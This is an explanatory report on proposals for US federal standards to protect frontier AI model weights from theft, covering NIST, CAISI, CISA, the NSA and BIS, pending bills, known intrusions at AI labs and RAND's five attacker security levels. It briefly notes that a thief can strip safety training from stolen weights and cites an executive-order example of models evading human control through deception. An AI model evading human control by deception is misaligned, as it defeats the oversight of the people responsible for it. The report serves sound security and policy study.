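# Proposals for federal technical standards to protect AI model weights from theft

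## What model weights are and what a federal standard would be

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company that built it. Since 2023, researchers, members of Congress and federal agencies have proposed that the US government define how frontier developers must protect their weights from theft. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate, has done much of the drafting so far. Backers of a standard disagree about who should write it, how specific it should be and who would check that companies follow it.

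### What a copied file contains

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. A simple layer calculates $y = f(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the input list, $W$ is a table of weights, $b$ is a list of other learned numbers called biases, and $f$ is a fixed function. Training changes $W$ and $b$ in many small steps until the model predicts its training text better. Those numbers contain everything the model has learned, and policy writing usually counts the biases as "weights" too. Engineers specify the architecture, which is the arrangement of the layers, in a comparatively short description written before training.

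The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. A model costs far more to train than to run. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, the research organization that developed a five-level scale of protection against theft, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At those prices, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. Newer models have since overtaken both, but this gap in cost is why people worry about theft of the weights, since a thief avoids paying for training. According to RAND, besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which an expert might infer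 from the structure of the weights.

Most of a developer's safeguards do not apply to a stolen copy of a model, because they run on the developer's own servers. When a company serves a model over the internet, it can check who opens an account, screen questions and answers with separate filters, keep logs and ban users. It can also switch off a hosted model for everyone within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026 under a government order, but it cannot switch off a stolen copy.

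Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, so this is one safeguard that remains in a stolen copy. It gives little protection against someone who holds the weights. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the co-lead of a cross-industry task force on protecting AI data centers, pointed out that a thief can remove this safety training after the theft. The thief can do so by training the model further.

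RAND singles out weights from a developer's other secrets partly for practical reasons. Many employees need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can leave with it in her head. Terabytes of weights are harder to move unnoticed, and most people who use a model at work never need to read the whole file, so a company can restrict access to it without stopping their work. Thiergart's talk gives the best reason to doubt that protecting weights is enough. Algorithmic secrets, the tricks that make training more efficient, can fit in a few lines of code, and they help a rival build its next model as well as the current one. A standard limited to weights covers the asset that is easiest to guard, which may not be the one a well-informed rival wants most.

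### Theft, open release and distillation

People often discuss weight theft together with other ways in which a model's abilities reach outsiders. They call for different defenses.

| | What the outsider gets | Do the developer's filters and logs apply? | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A copy of the file, without permission | No | No |
| Open release | A copy of the file, by the developer's choice | No | No |
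| Distillation | Answers, used to train a different model | Only while the outsider collects answers | It can close accounts but cannot recall the new model |
| Stolen access key | Use of the hosted model on someone else's bill | Yes | Yes, by canceling the key |

Openly releasing a model's weights has the same technical result as theft, since anyone can then download, alter and run the model. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, while the leading US companies mostly keep theirs private. RAND leaves published models out of its analysis because there is no use in protecting one copy of a file that is already public.

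Open models still matter to the case for a standard because they limit how long secret weights stay valuable. NIST estimated that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, trailred leading US systems by around four months on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. If that gap persists and is similar for other skills, stealing today's weights gains a thief about four months over waiting for a comparable open model, which skeptics of expensive security can fairly cite. Thiergart replies that security would matter even after China caught up, because rivals would have more reason to sabotage each other's models and other capable states would still want to attack. That is a good argument for guarding the data center, but a weaker one for keeping the weights secret. Companies can also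 stop releasing their models openly. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, as Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood said that Chinese developers open fraudulent accounts, put questions to an American model in bulk, keep the answers as synthetic data and train their own models on it. The weights never leave the American company's servers. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account,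 a volume an ordinary busy customer could also produce.

Distillation is not improper in itself, and developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* objects to distillation through fake accounts, proxy networks or breaches of a company's terms of service. A rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights would not have stopped any of those 16 million exchanges, but identity checks and usage limits might have.

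The theft of access keys is also confused with the theft of weights. Wiz, a cybersecurity firm, counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In one case Wiz traced, attackers used a company's stolen key to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon's Bedrock service in 30 hours. They used a model without authorization but did not take its weights.

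### Guideline, standard, baseline and regulation

Writers on this subject use "standard" for nearly any official document about security. To show how these documents differ, the invented examples below all use the same requirement, that two people must approve any copy of the weights.

| Form | How it might read | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | "Developers should consider having a second person approve copies of model weights." | Nothing happens. |
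| Standard | "The storage system shall block any copy of the weights until two authorized employees, neither of whom manages the other, have approved it, and shall log both approvals." | An assessor can test the system and report that it fails. |
| Baseline | "Every covered developer shall have two-person approval, encryption of stored weights and monitoring of outgoing traffic." | The developer falls below the agreed minimum. |
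| Regulation | "A covered developer that copies weights without two-person approval is liable for a civil penalty." | The government can fine it. |

Unlike a guideline, which gives advice, a standard sets requirements precise enough to test. A security baseline is the minimum set of protections that every covered organization is expected to have, and a regulation makes requirements legally binding. One document can serve as several of these. For example, NIST's SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security controls (specific safeguards), and its companion, SP 800-53B, selects baselines from it for systems of low, moderate and high impact. NIST is also planning guidance on AI systems, and its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organization already has the moderate baseline in place.

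A voluntary standard becomes mandatory when a law or contract requires companies to follow it. For example, NIST's SP 800-171 lists protections for sensitive but unclassified information on contractors' computers. NIST has no power to make companies follow it, but the Defense Department has for years required its contractors to do so through a standard contract clause. A contractor that ignores the list is in breach of contract. Congress could do the same for model weights by passing a law that requires frontier developers to follow a specific NIST publication.

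"Should consider" is sensible wording in a voluntary guideline, but if a contract incorporates it, a developer can comply by considering a measure and then declining it. Drafters who expect others to cite their text later therefore need to start with wording that would also work as a requirement.

### Which agencies can compel a developer

NIST says its computer security laboratory is responsible for developing standards and guidelines to protect information in federal systems, other than national security information. Federal law requires civilian agencies to apply NIST's core security requirements to their own systems, but private AI companies can choose whether to follow them.

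The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The center is part of NIST and has no more power than NIST does. It tests models and writes guidance. Its best-known text on this subject is NIST AI 800-1, a draft on misuse risk that covers model theft among other things. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the draft as "voluntary best practices." In August 2026 the center had no permanent head, and Representative Ro Khanna raised the vacancy with the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

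The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian networks and critical infrastructure. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. It can offer private developers advice, warnings and help after an attack, but it cannot order them to adopt a particular security control.

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence and oversees the security of the government's classified and military systems. It can set binding requirements for the agencies that run those systems, and these requirements also affect contractors who work on them. Its role in AI companies' commercial business is advisory. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a nonbinding public warning that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued in September 2026 about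 distillation by six China-based companies.

The Commerce Department, which houses NIST, can already compel a frontier developer to act because it administers export controls. In June 2026 it used them to restrict foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, citing a national security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after eighteen days of negotiation, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office. That order governed who could use the models, whereas a standard for protecting weights would list measures for securing the files.

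### Chronology

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on October 30, 2023. NIST issued *SP 800-218A (Initial Public Draft)* (2024), on secure development of AI models, on April 29, 2024, and replaced it with the final version on July 26. RAND published its final report on weights in May 2024, and AISI released the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 in July. AISI released the second draft on January 15, 2025, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20. AISI became CAISI in June 2025, and the White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) covers NIST's August 2025 announcement of security overlays (adapted selections of its controls) for AI. NIST issued an outline of one overlay in January 2026. On April 30, Senator Banks's office (2026) published letters asking AI companies whether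 they can robustly secure their weights. The Commerce Department imposed and lifted export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the NSA, FBI and CISA warned about distillation in September.

### The public record of theft

As of early December 2026, no outsider is publicly confirmed to have broken into a frontier developer and stolen the weights of a closed model. There is also no publicly documented attempt in which a named developer's weights were the confirmed target.

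RAND points to one clear leak, and possibly a second, of a model that ranked among the best available at the time. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and someone soon posted them online. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. Both leaks seem to have started with people who had authorized access, so they are evidence about sharing and insiders more than about hacking.

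Hackers and insiders have taken or gained access to other confidential information from AI companies. A Reuters investigation, published by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, lists several cases. In 2023 an intruder took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal Slack channels. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and then into internal systems, including the company's main code repository. OpenAI told Reuters that the repository does not hold weights. In October another startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had gained access to Anthropic's Slack channels, where staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said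 the data accessed included business contacts and basic user records.

In the case that drew the most attention in late 2026, the Justice Department accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. On October 13, it announced a charge of intercepting conversations (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that the man had improperly accessed or exfiltrated weights (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). Prosecutors have since said that many recordings found on his computer may contain trade secrets. He denies stealing any for Saudi Arabia, and the judge has questioned holding him without evidence of a more serious crime (UA.News, *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi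 authorities*).

Google researchers found in September 2026 that Chinese hackers were targeting proprietary AI research and models at AI labs and in government, healthcare and the media, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*. This general finding is the closest thing to a public report of specific attempts to steal models.

It is hard to judge how reassuring the lack of a confirmed theft is. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer with weak monitoring might never notice. The assurances about OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents come largely from the companies themselves, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet. But none of the known intrusions at frontier developers is known to have reached the weights, which is consistent with companies guarding them better than their chat channels.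 The record supports the claim that outsiders and insiders can get deep into these companies, but not yet the claim that anyone has stolen a closed frontier model.

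## Who would write the standard: NIST, CISA or a new office

Most of the first proposals for federal rules on frontier models would have given an agency the power to license developers. Only some would also have required developers to protect their models from theft. Since 2025, members of Congress have asked for less, mainly security advice from existing agencies. Those agencies could start sooner than a new regulator, but most cannot require private developers to do anything.

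### The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

An early proposal, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), called for the government to require a license to develop frontier models and to impose especially strict security on them, including during training, but did not name an agency. Muehlhauser worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board, but wrote on behalf of neither. The security rules would cover computers, buildings and staff to limit the spread of dangerous models. He thought they would be hard to apply without licensing, which would show the government who was building these models. He warned that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of his ideas in enough detail to carry them out immediately.

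Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent oversight body in the framework they released in September 2023. Developers of models like GPT-4 would register with it, and a licensed company would need programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The framework did not make security of the weights a condition of the license. To protect national security, the senators relied on export controls, sanctions and other limits on transfers to countries such as China and Russia. Those rules restrain companies that want to send a model abroad, but they would not stop a thief.

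The senators wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the new body's staff, to keep the industry from capturing it. The executive director of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had already told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new organization to license AI software.

Theft mattered much more in *Defense in Depth*, the plan that Gladstone AI wrote for the State Department in February 2024. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) drew on conversations with more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies, AI labs and elsewhere. They argued that competition was pushing labs to neglect security, and that someone could steal the most advanced systems and use them against the United States. They asked Congress to create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to write rules and grant licenses. Until it existed, the executive branch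 would impose safeguards, and an interagency task force would oversee them.

Harris and colleagues measured the protection a set of rules gives by "breakout" time, which is how long an outsider would need to train from scratch a model equal to the best one. In their example regime, the target is 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Someone who steals the weights skips the training, so one theft could eliminate the whole 18 months. Limits on chips and training cannot make up for that, which is a good reason to put weight security near the center of any licensing scheme.

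In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King left the choice of agency open. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) lists four candidates and a reason for each:

- An interagency body could bring experts from different departments together. The senators' model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks.
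- The Commerce Department already has NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on commercial technology.
- The Energy Department oversees the national laboratories, knows supercomputing and has long experience with classified information.
- A new agency could take on risks that do not fit neatly within any existing agency's jurisdiction.

Whichever body Congress picked, developers would notify it before training a frontier model and would follow cybersecurity standards to prevent leaks and theft. The senators wrote that developers "could be required" to report on their cybersecurity. Developers would also need a license before release, but the senators wanted the licensing review to consider only safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. A company with poorly guarded weights might therefore have passed the review while breaking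 the separate security rule.

*A Playbook for AI Policy* (Whitaker, 2024), written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, made the most specific proposal of that year. It called for BIS to require advanced AI labs to meet NIST's SP 800-171, the list of protections that defense contractors already follow, or something stricter. The plan needed no new agency because NIST had already written the standard and BIS could already regulate exports. Whitaker rejected the State Department's stricter rules for weapons technology because they require everyone who works with the controlled technology to be a "U.S. person" (roughly, a citizen or permanent resident), and AI labs depend on foreign researchers.

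Whitaker worried most about the theft of algorithmic secrets. He thought a rival who stole two years of improvements in training methods could build a far better model at no extra cost, and that guarding those secrets would hold adversaries back more than export controls on chips. His proposal therefore covers these secrets as well as the weights, which addresses Thiergart's objection that a rival may want the methods more than the weights.

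Romney's group eventually settled on the Commerce Department. On December 19, 2024, the group and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary, according to Hassan's office (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The under secretary would have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards before release, with a presumption in favor of approval.

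The bill was stronger on theft than the framework. A separate section would have required developers to implement cybersecurity standards against breaches and theft of intellectual property, and the bill would have penalized companies that broke its rules. It lapsed when that Congress ended, about two weeks after the sponsors introduced it. Romney had hoped it would be a starting point for the next Congress and the incoming administration.

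None of these proposals gives the job to CISA, which is surprising because the agency's work is protecting networks from intruders. One likely reason is that most of them cover weapons risks as well as theft. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes skills that CISA does not specialize in. CISA did have a role in a narrower 2024 Senate bill, S. 4230, which would have had NIST work with it on a voluntary database of AI security and safety incidents. The database would have helped agencies learn from thefts, but it was not a plan for preventing them.

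### Security advice from existing agencies

The bill that deals most directly with model theft, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), would have the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center write a security "playbook" on the weaknesses of advanced AI systems and how to defend them. Representative Darin LaHood and colleagues proposed it in June 2025, and Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version in November, as FedScoop reported. SC Media, in *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*, expected the playbook to cover theft of weights, insider threats and espionage.

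According to a summary of the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* by PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, the NSA would first have to identify the parts of a model and the development insights whose theft would most help an adversary. It would interview developers, visit their facilities and give them an unclassified version of the playbook. Developers could decline to follow the best practices they receive.

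Copies of the two versions from early 2026 show that neither had become law. The law firm Steptoe's (2026) tracker of selected AI bills, dated June 16, lists only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted, and that law covers intimate images posted without consent. Such trackers can miss enacted provisions because Congress often passes a small bill's text inside a much larger one, such as the annual defense authorization.

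President Trump also turned to existing agencies in an executive order he signed on June 2, 2026. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order directed agencies to develop cybersecurity standards for advanced AI quickly. Rosen reports in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that the order gave CISA's department the separate task of issuing, within 30 days, directives and guidance to make cybersecurity tools and services easier to get. Such directives do not bind frontier developers.

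Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, proposed in July, would divide the work among several agencies. Commerce would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST within 90 days. NIST, Commerce, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury would each choose at least one member, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies. Members would need top-secret clearances, and the Director of National Intelligence would make sure they could see relevant threat information.

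The board would have good information but little power over security. It would recommend cybersecurity measures, which companies could ignore without penalty, and develop ways for companies to assess the risk from their own employees. It would have to meet within 120 days, but Warner set no deadline for the recommendations and left the timetable to the board's bylaws.

The bill would fine developers that don't give the NSA's AI center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The fine would be at least $100,000 a day, after a seven-day period to correct the violation. The NSA would test the model and share voluntary guidance based on the results. A developer that gave access on time would not be fined for ignoring the guidance, even if it protected its weights badly.

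The 21-day rule would also apply only when a company prepared to release a model, but a thief could copy the weights earlier, during training or internal use. If the company complied by sending the NSA a copy, that copy would need guarding too.

Warner's draft bill would have CISA bring together companies and other interested groups within 90 days to develop best practices for the AI supply chain, including ways to keep foreign adversaries out of developers' systems. The NSA would run a pilot program of at least three years to share intelligence with AI companies that serve the federal government, but the bill would expressly bar that program from setting standards, requirements or best practices. The copy on Warner's website still has blanks for the bill's number and committee.

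### How the candidates compare

These proposals put forward five main candidates. The table compares them as possible authors of a standard for protecting weights.

| Body | Technical skill | Access to intelligence | Power over private developers | Staff | Industry trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, with CAISI | Writes federal security catalogs and tests frontier models | Relies on other agencies | None | In place, but CAISI had no permanent head in August 2026 | Several leading developers already work with CAISI |
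| CISA | Defends networks and responds to attacks | Relies partly on other agencies | None | In place, with many other duties | Little direct evidence |
| NSA | Secures classified and military systems | Collects its own | None over commercial work | Already has an AI Security Center | Companies may hesitate to let in an intelligence agency |
| BIS | Knows export controls better than computer security | Relies on other agencies | Can restrict exports | In place, but Whitaker wants its technology upgraded | Companies deal with it as a regulator |
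| New office | Depends on whom it can hire | Depends on the law creating it | Whatever Congress grants | None until Congress pays for it | Unknown |

Many of the proposals combine agencies because no single agency does well on every criterion in the table. Whitaker paired a standard written by NIST with BIS's authority, and Warner would put people chosen by CISA and the NSA on a board inside NIST. The table omits the Energy Department because Romney's group dropped it when they wrote their bill, although the department has long experience keeping nuclear secrets from foreign states.

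### NIST's lack of power and CAISI's small role

NIST cannot enforce a standard, which is the usual objection to having it write one. This is a weak reason to choose another author, since Congress or another agency could make a NIST standard binding, as the Defense Department did with SP 800-171. The objection is much stronger against a plan that ends when NIST publishes the standard, because a company could then save money by skipping an expensive control and face no legal consequence.

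Some lawmakers have wanted to keep NIST's advice voluntary. A bill summary from the Senate Commerce Committee describes an AI institute that would promote "technology-neutral voluntary standards" and vary its guidance with a company's size and a system's risks. Giving small companies some leeway is sensible for most software, but a foreign intelligence service would try just as hard to steal frontier weights from a small company as from a large one.

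Secret information is a harder problem for NIST. If the NSA knew that a foreign service was recruiting data center technicians and NIST did not, NIST might put effort into encryption that would be better spent on staff checks and two-person approval. NIST could ask the NSA to review its drafts, but engineers without clearances could not use a standard that depended on classified reports. Warner's bill suggests that the NSA's pilot program use "tear lines", which mark where the secret part of a report ends and the part that others may read begins. NIST could work from the readable parts of similar reports.

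CAISI is the part of NIST that works most closely with frontier developers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it arranged to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and that officials from across the government can join the testing through a task force, sometimes in classified settings. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* asks the government to strengthen CAISI as its main institution for frontier AI safety. That support makes cooperation easier, although a company may also prefer CAISI because it cannot impose fines.

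Testing models is also different from protecting them. CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software, but a model could pass every test while its weights sat on a poorly guarded server. To write a good standard for weights, CAISI would need experts in storage systems, data centers and insider threats as well as model testing. The rest of NIST has much of that expertise, so CAISI would have to work closely with it.

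CAISI's position is also unsettled. Chris Fall was its director when it announced those testing agreements, but by August it had no permanent head. NIST later removed its press release about the agreements from its website. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote on LinkedIn that CAISI still had to define and publish what it was testing for.

Developers already face some of this uncertainty. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." If that is right, a company could spend months improving its security without knowing whether it would satisfy officials. A voluntary NIST standard would at least give companies and officials a common text to debate.

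### CISA and the NSA as authors

The best argument for CISA is that it helps organizations recover from attacks and so sees which defenses failed. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan drew on that experience when it encouraged CISA to add AI to its incident response instructions, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The plan also recommended that CAISI work with industry to include AI in standards for incident response teams. Both proposals concern what to do after an attack, whereas a standard for weights has to prevent theft, because nobody can reverse it.

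A common concern about CISA is whether it has enough staff. Warner's bill alone would give it 90 days to start the supply-chain work, 180 days to begin updating the public catalog of known software flaws, and a year to help NIST build an incident database. The bill authorizes no money for any of this. The June executive order had already given CISA a 30-day deadline, so it might not have many experts available to draft a detailed standard for a handful of companies. It looks more useful as a reviewer that can tell NIST which controls fail in real attacks.

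The NSA knows more about foreign attackers than the other candidates. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the agency offer voluntary threat detection where developers store frontier weights. The NSA would do this by extending its existing partnership program with industry, so the work could begin without a new law if companies agreed.

Letting the NSA write the rules is harder to defend. The advocacy group ControlAI advises Congress against moving the AI Safety Institute into the intelligence community or the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. It argues that rules on "U.S. persons", which limit what intelligence agencies may do with information about Americans, would make it difficult to work with American AI companies. Voluntary partnerships are possible despite this difficulty, but they are easier to arrange than a system that requires every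 frontier developer to open its security records to an agency that also collects foreign intelligence. Many of those developers' researchers are foreign citizens, and some might reasonably object.

Warner's pilot program would give the NSA a more workable role, telling companies what attackers are doing and leaving the standards to others. The playbook bill would also have the NSA recommend defenses. NIST could turn those recommendations into precise requirements without having to guess which attackers matter.

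### How long a new office would take

Congress could design a new office for the job, an advantage no existing agency has. It could give the office authority over private developers, access to classified information and a mission that a later administration could not change on its own. The AI Safety Institute changed its name and purpose in 2025 without an act of Congress. An office established by law would be harder to redirect, although a president could still leave its top job empty. ControlAI has suggested a bipartisan commission similar to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in 2025 RAND proposed a new institute within the Commerce Department.

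The strongest objection to a new office is the time it would take to set up. It would need a law, a budget, a leader and staff before it could write anything. Harris and colleagues planned for this delay by proposing interim measures for the first one to three years and making the new agency part of a system for four years and beyond. Romney's group suggested borrowing experts from other agencies, which would speed up hiring but take those experts from agencies that were still doing the work.

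Developers train new models in much less than four years, so an office that opened in four years would be writing rules for models that nobody can describe today. Anyone who stole weights in the meantime would keep them. Supporters of a new office can answer that the delay is partly the result of waiting, and that opponents could raise the same objection in 2030 if nobody starts. If Congress had created an office when Muehlhauser proposed licensing in April 2023, the four years would end in April 2027, a few months from now.

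NIST could write the first standard with help from the NSA and CISA, and Congress could later hand it to a new office with legal power. The risk is that Congress would consider the job finished once the standard was published. A firm date in the law for making the requirements binding would reduce that risk, but Warner's bill does not have one.

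## Which developers, models and attackers the standard covers

Before listing any controls, a standard has to specify which developers must comply, how capable an attacker they must be able to stop, and whether it protects only weights or also code and research methods. The choice of attacker affects the cost most. Ordinary corporate security can stop a hobbyist, but stopping a major intelligence agency's top-priority operation would take measures that RAND judged infeasible in 2024.

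### Which developers must comply

The best-known federal definition of a powerful model comes from Executive Order 14110, and NIST used it in the first draft of AI 800-1. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, quote it in their comments on that draft. Most of them work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, but they wrote for themselves. Under the order, a "dual-use foundation model" met five tests:

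- It learned from broad data.
- It generally used self-supervision, which means learning by predicting parts of the training data itself.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It worked across a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

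The size test is easy to apply, but many models meet it. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 self-supervised models with tens of billions of parameters, or about 120 excluding specialized ones such as models of biological sequences. Whether the guidance covers a model therefore depends mostly on the last test, which is vague. Schuett and colleagues thought few models, if any, posed serious risks at the time, but that cautious companies might still assume the guidance applied to them.

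A software company with a private 30-billion-parameter model that answers customers' questions might pay for protection that nobody needs, because its lawyers can't rule out that someone could "easily" modify the model to do harm. A small model built to design proteins could be far more dangerous, yet too small and specialized to be covered. Schuett and colleagues point to such biological design tools as a possible gap. They would keep some ambiguity in the definition but have NIST list clear cases on both sides. For example, NIST could include any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and exclude models that handle only images.

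That figure is a training-compute threshold, a limit based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a language model, engineers estimate the total as $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about $10^{26}$ operations. A developer can estimate this total before training begins, so the rule can protect the weights as soon as the first copy is saved.

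A fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report, note that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, matching today's $10^{26}$-operation model after $t$ months would take

$$C(t) = 10^{26} \times 2^{-t/8}$$

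operations. After two years that is one eighth of the original figure, well under the line.

The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how a threshold could miss a capable developer. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, public reports suggest that two of its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks while using about a tenth of the compute. An American company that did the same and kept its weights secret could have a model worth stealing but no duty to protect it. The widely quoted $5.6 million price of DeepSeek's final training run understates the company's size, since analysts put its total hardware spending well above $500 million. An agency could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring in more ordinary models.

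A capability threshold measures the danger more directly. The standard might apply, for example, to any model that scores above a set mark at finding software flaws. But a developer can test a model only once it exists, so a thief could copy the weights before the test. The result can also go out of date, because cheap improvements made after training can greatly increase what a model can do. Suppose a model falls just short of the mark in March, so its developer leaves it on an ordinary server. In June someone finds a better way to connect such models to software tools, and the same weights now pass the mark. Anyone who copied them in March has the stronger model too. One sensible remedy, which RAND mentions, is to protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them.

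Company size is the easiest criterion for coverage to check, but the least related to the danger. A rule for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue could apply to a supermarket chain that trains a modest model for its own staff, but would exclude a startup with forty employees and almost no revenue that has a billion dollars from investors to spend on training.

The most workable approach is probably to apply the standard to models above a compute threshold and adjust its coverage with capability tests, which could add dangerous models below the threshold and exempt harmless ones above it. Schuett and colleagues would also consider whether a developer can afford the more costly practices. That makes sense for much of NIST's guidance on misuse, but spies will not try less hard to steal weights because a company is small. Giving small companies extra time or government help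 would be safer than weakening their requirements.

The standard also has to cover the weights wherever they are stored or used. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, a developer's internal use, public access over the internet, and a separate organization's computers. The Mistral leak came from a customer's employee, so a standard that applied only inside the developer's buildings might not have prevented it. The developer would have to pass its obligations on to any customer or cloud company that holds a copy.

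### How capable an attacker to plan for

A requirement to keep weights "secure" means little unless the standard specifies which attackers to defend against. RAND's 2024 report is the most detailed public attempt to specify them. It draws on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts: six national security officials, six security specialists from industry, eight security staff and six other senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

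The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. These range from guessing passwords to bribing employees, tampering with suppliers' products and seizing a building by military force. The researchers included an attack if they found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts said it had happened in secret. The list includes distillation, so a standard that adopted the whole list would have to cover more than theft of the file.

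Experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming that the target was an average technology company with basic security. As a starting point, RAND assigned defenses against an attack $v$ to the level

$$L(v) = \min\{k : s_k(v) > 1\},$$

where $s_k(v)$ is the score for attacker class $k$. If an attack scored 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for the fourth, the defense against it would first appear at security level 4 (SL4). Eight of the 38 attacks were likely feasible only for the top two classes. The researchers then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts, partly so that one failed control would not expose the weights.

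Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions of the five classes, which set rough upper limits on each attacker's resources:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal group; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
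| SL4 | 100, with state support | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group |
| SL5 | 1,000, with state support | Years | $1 billion | A top state, on one of its highest priorities |

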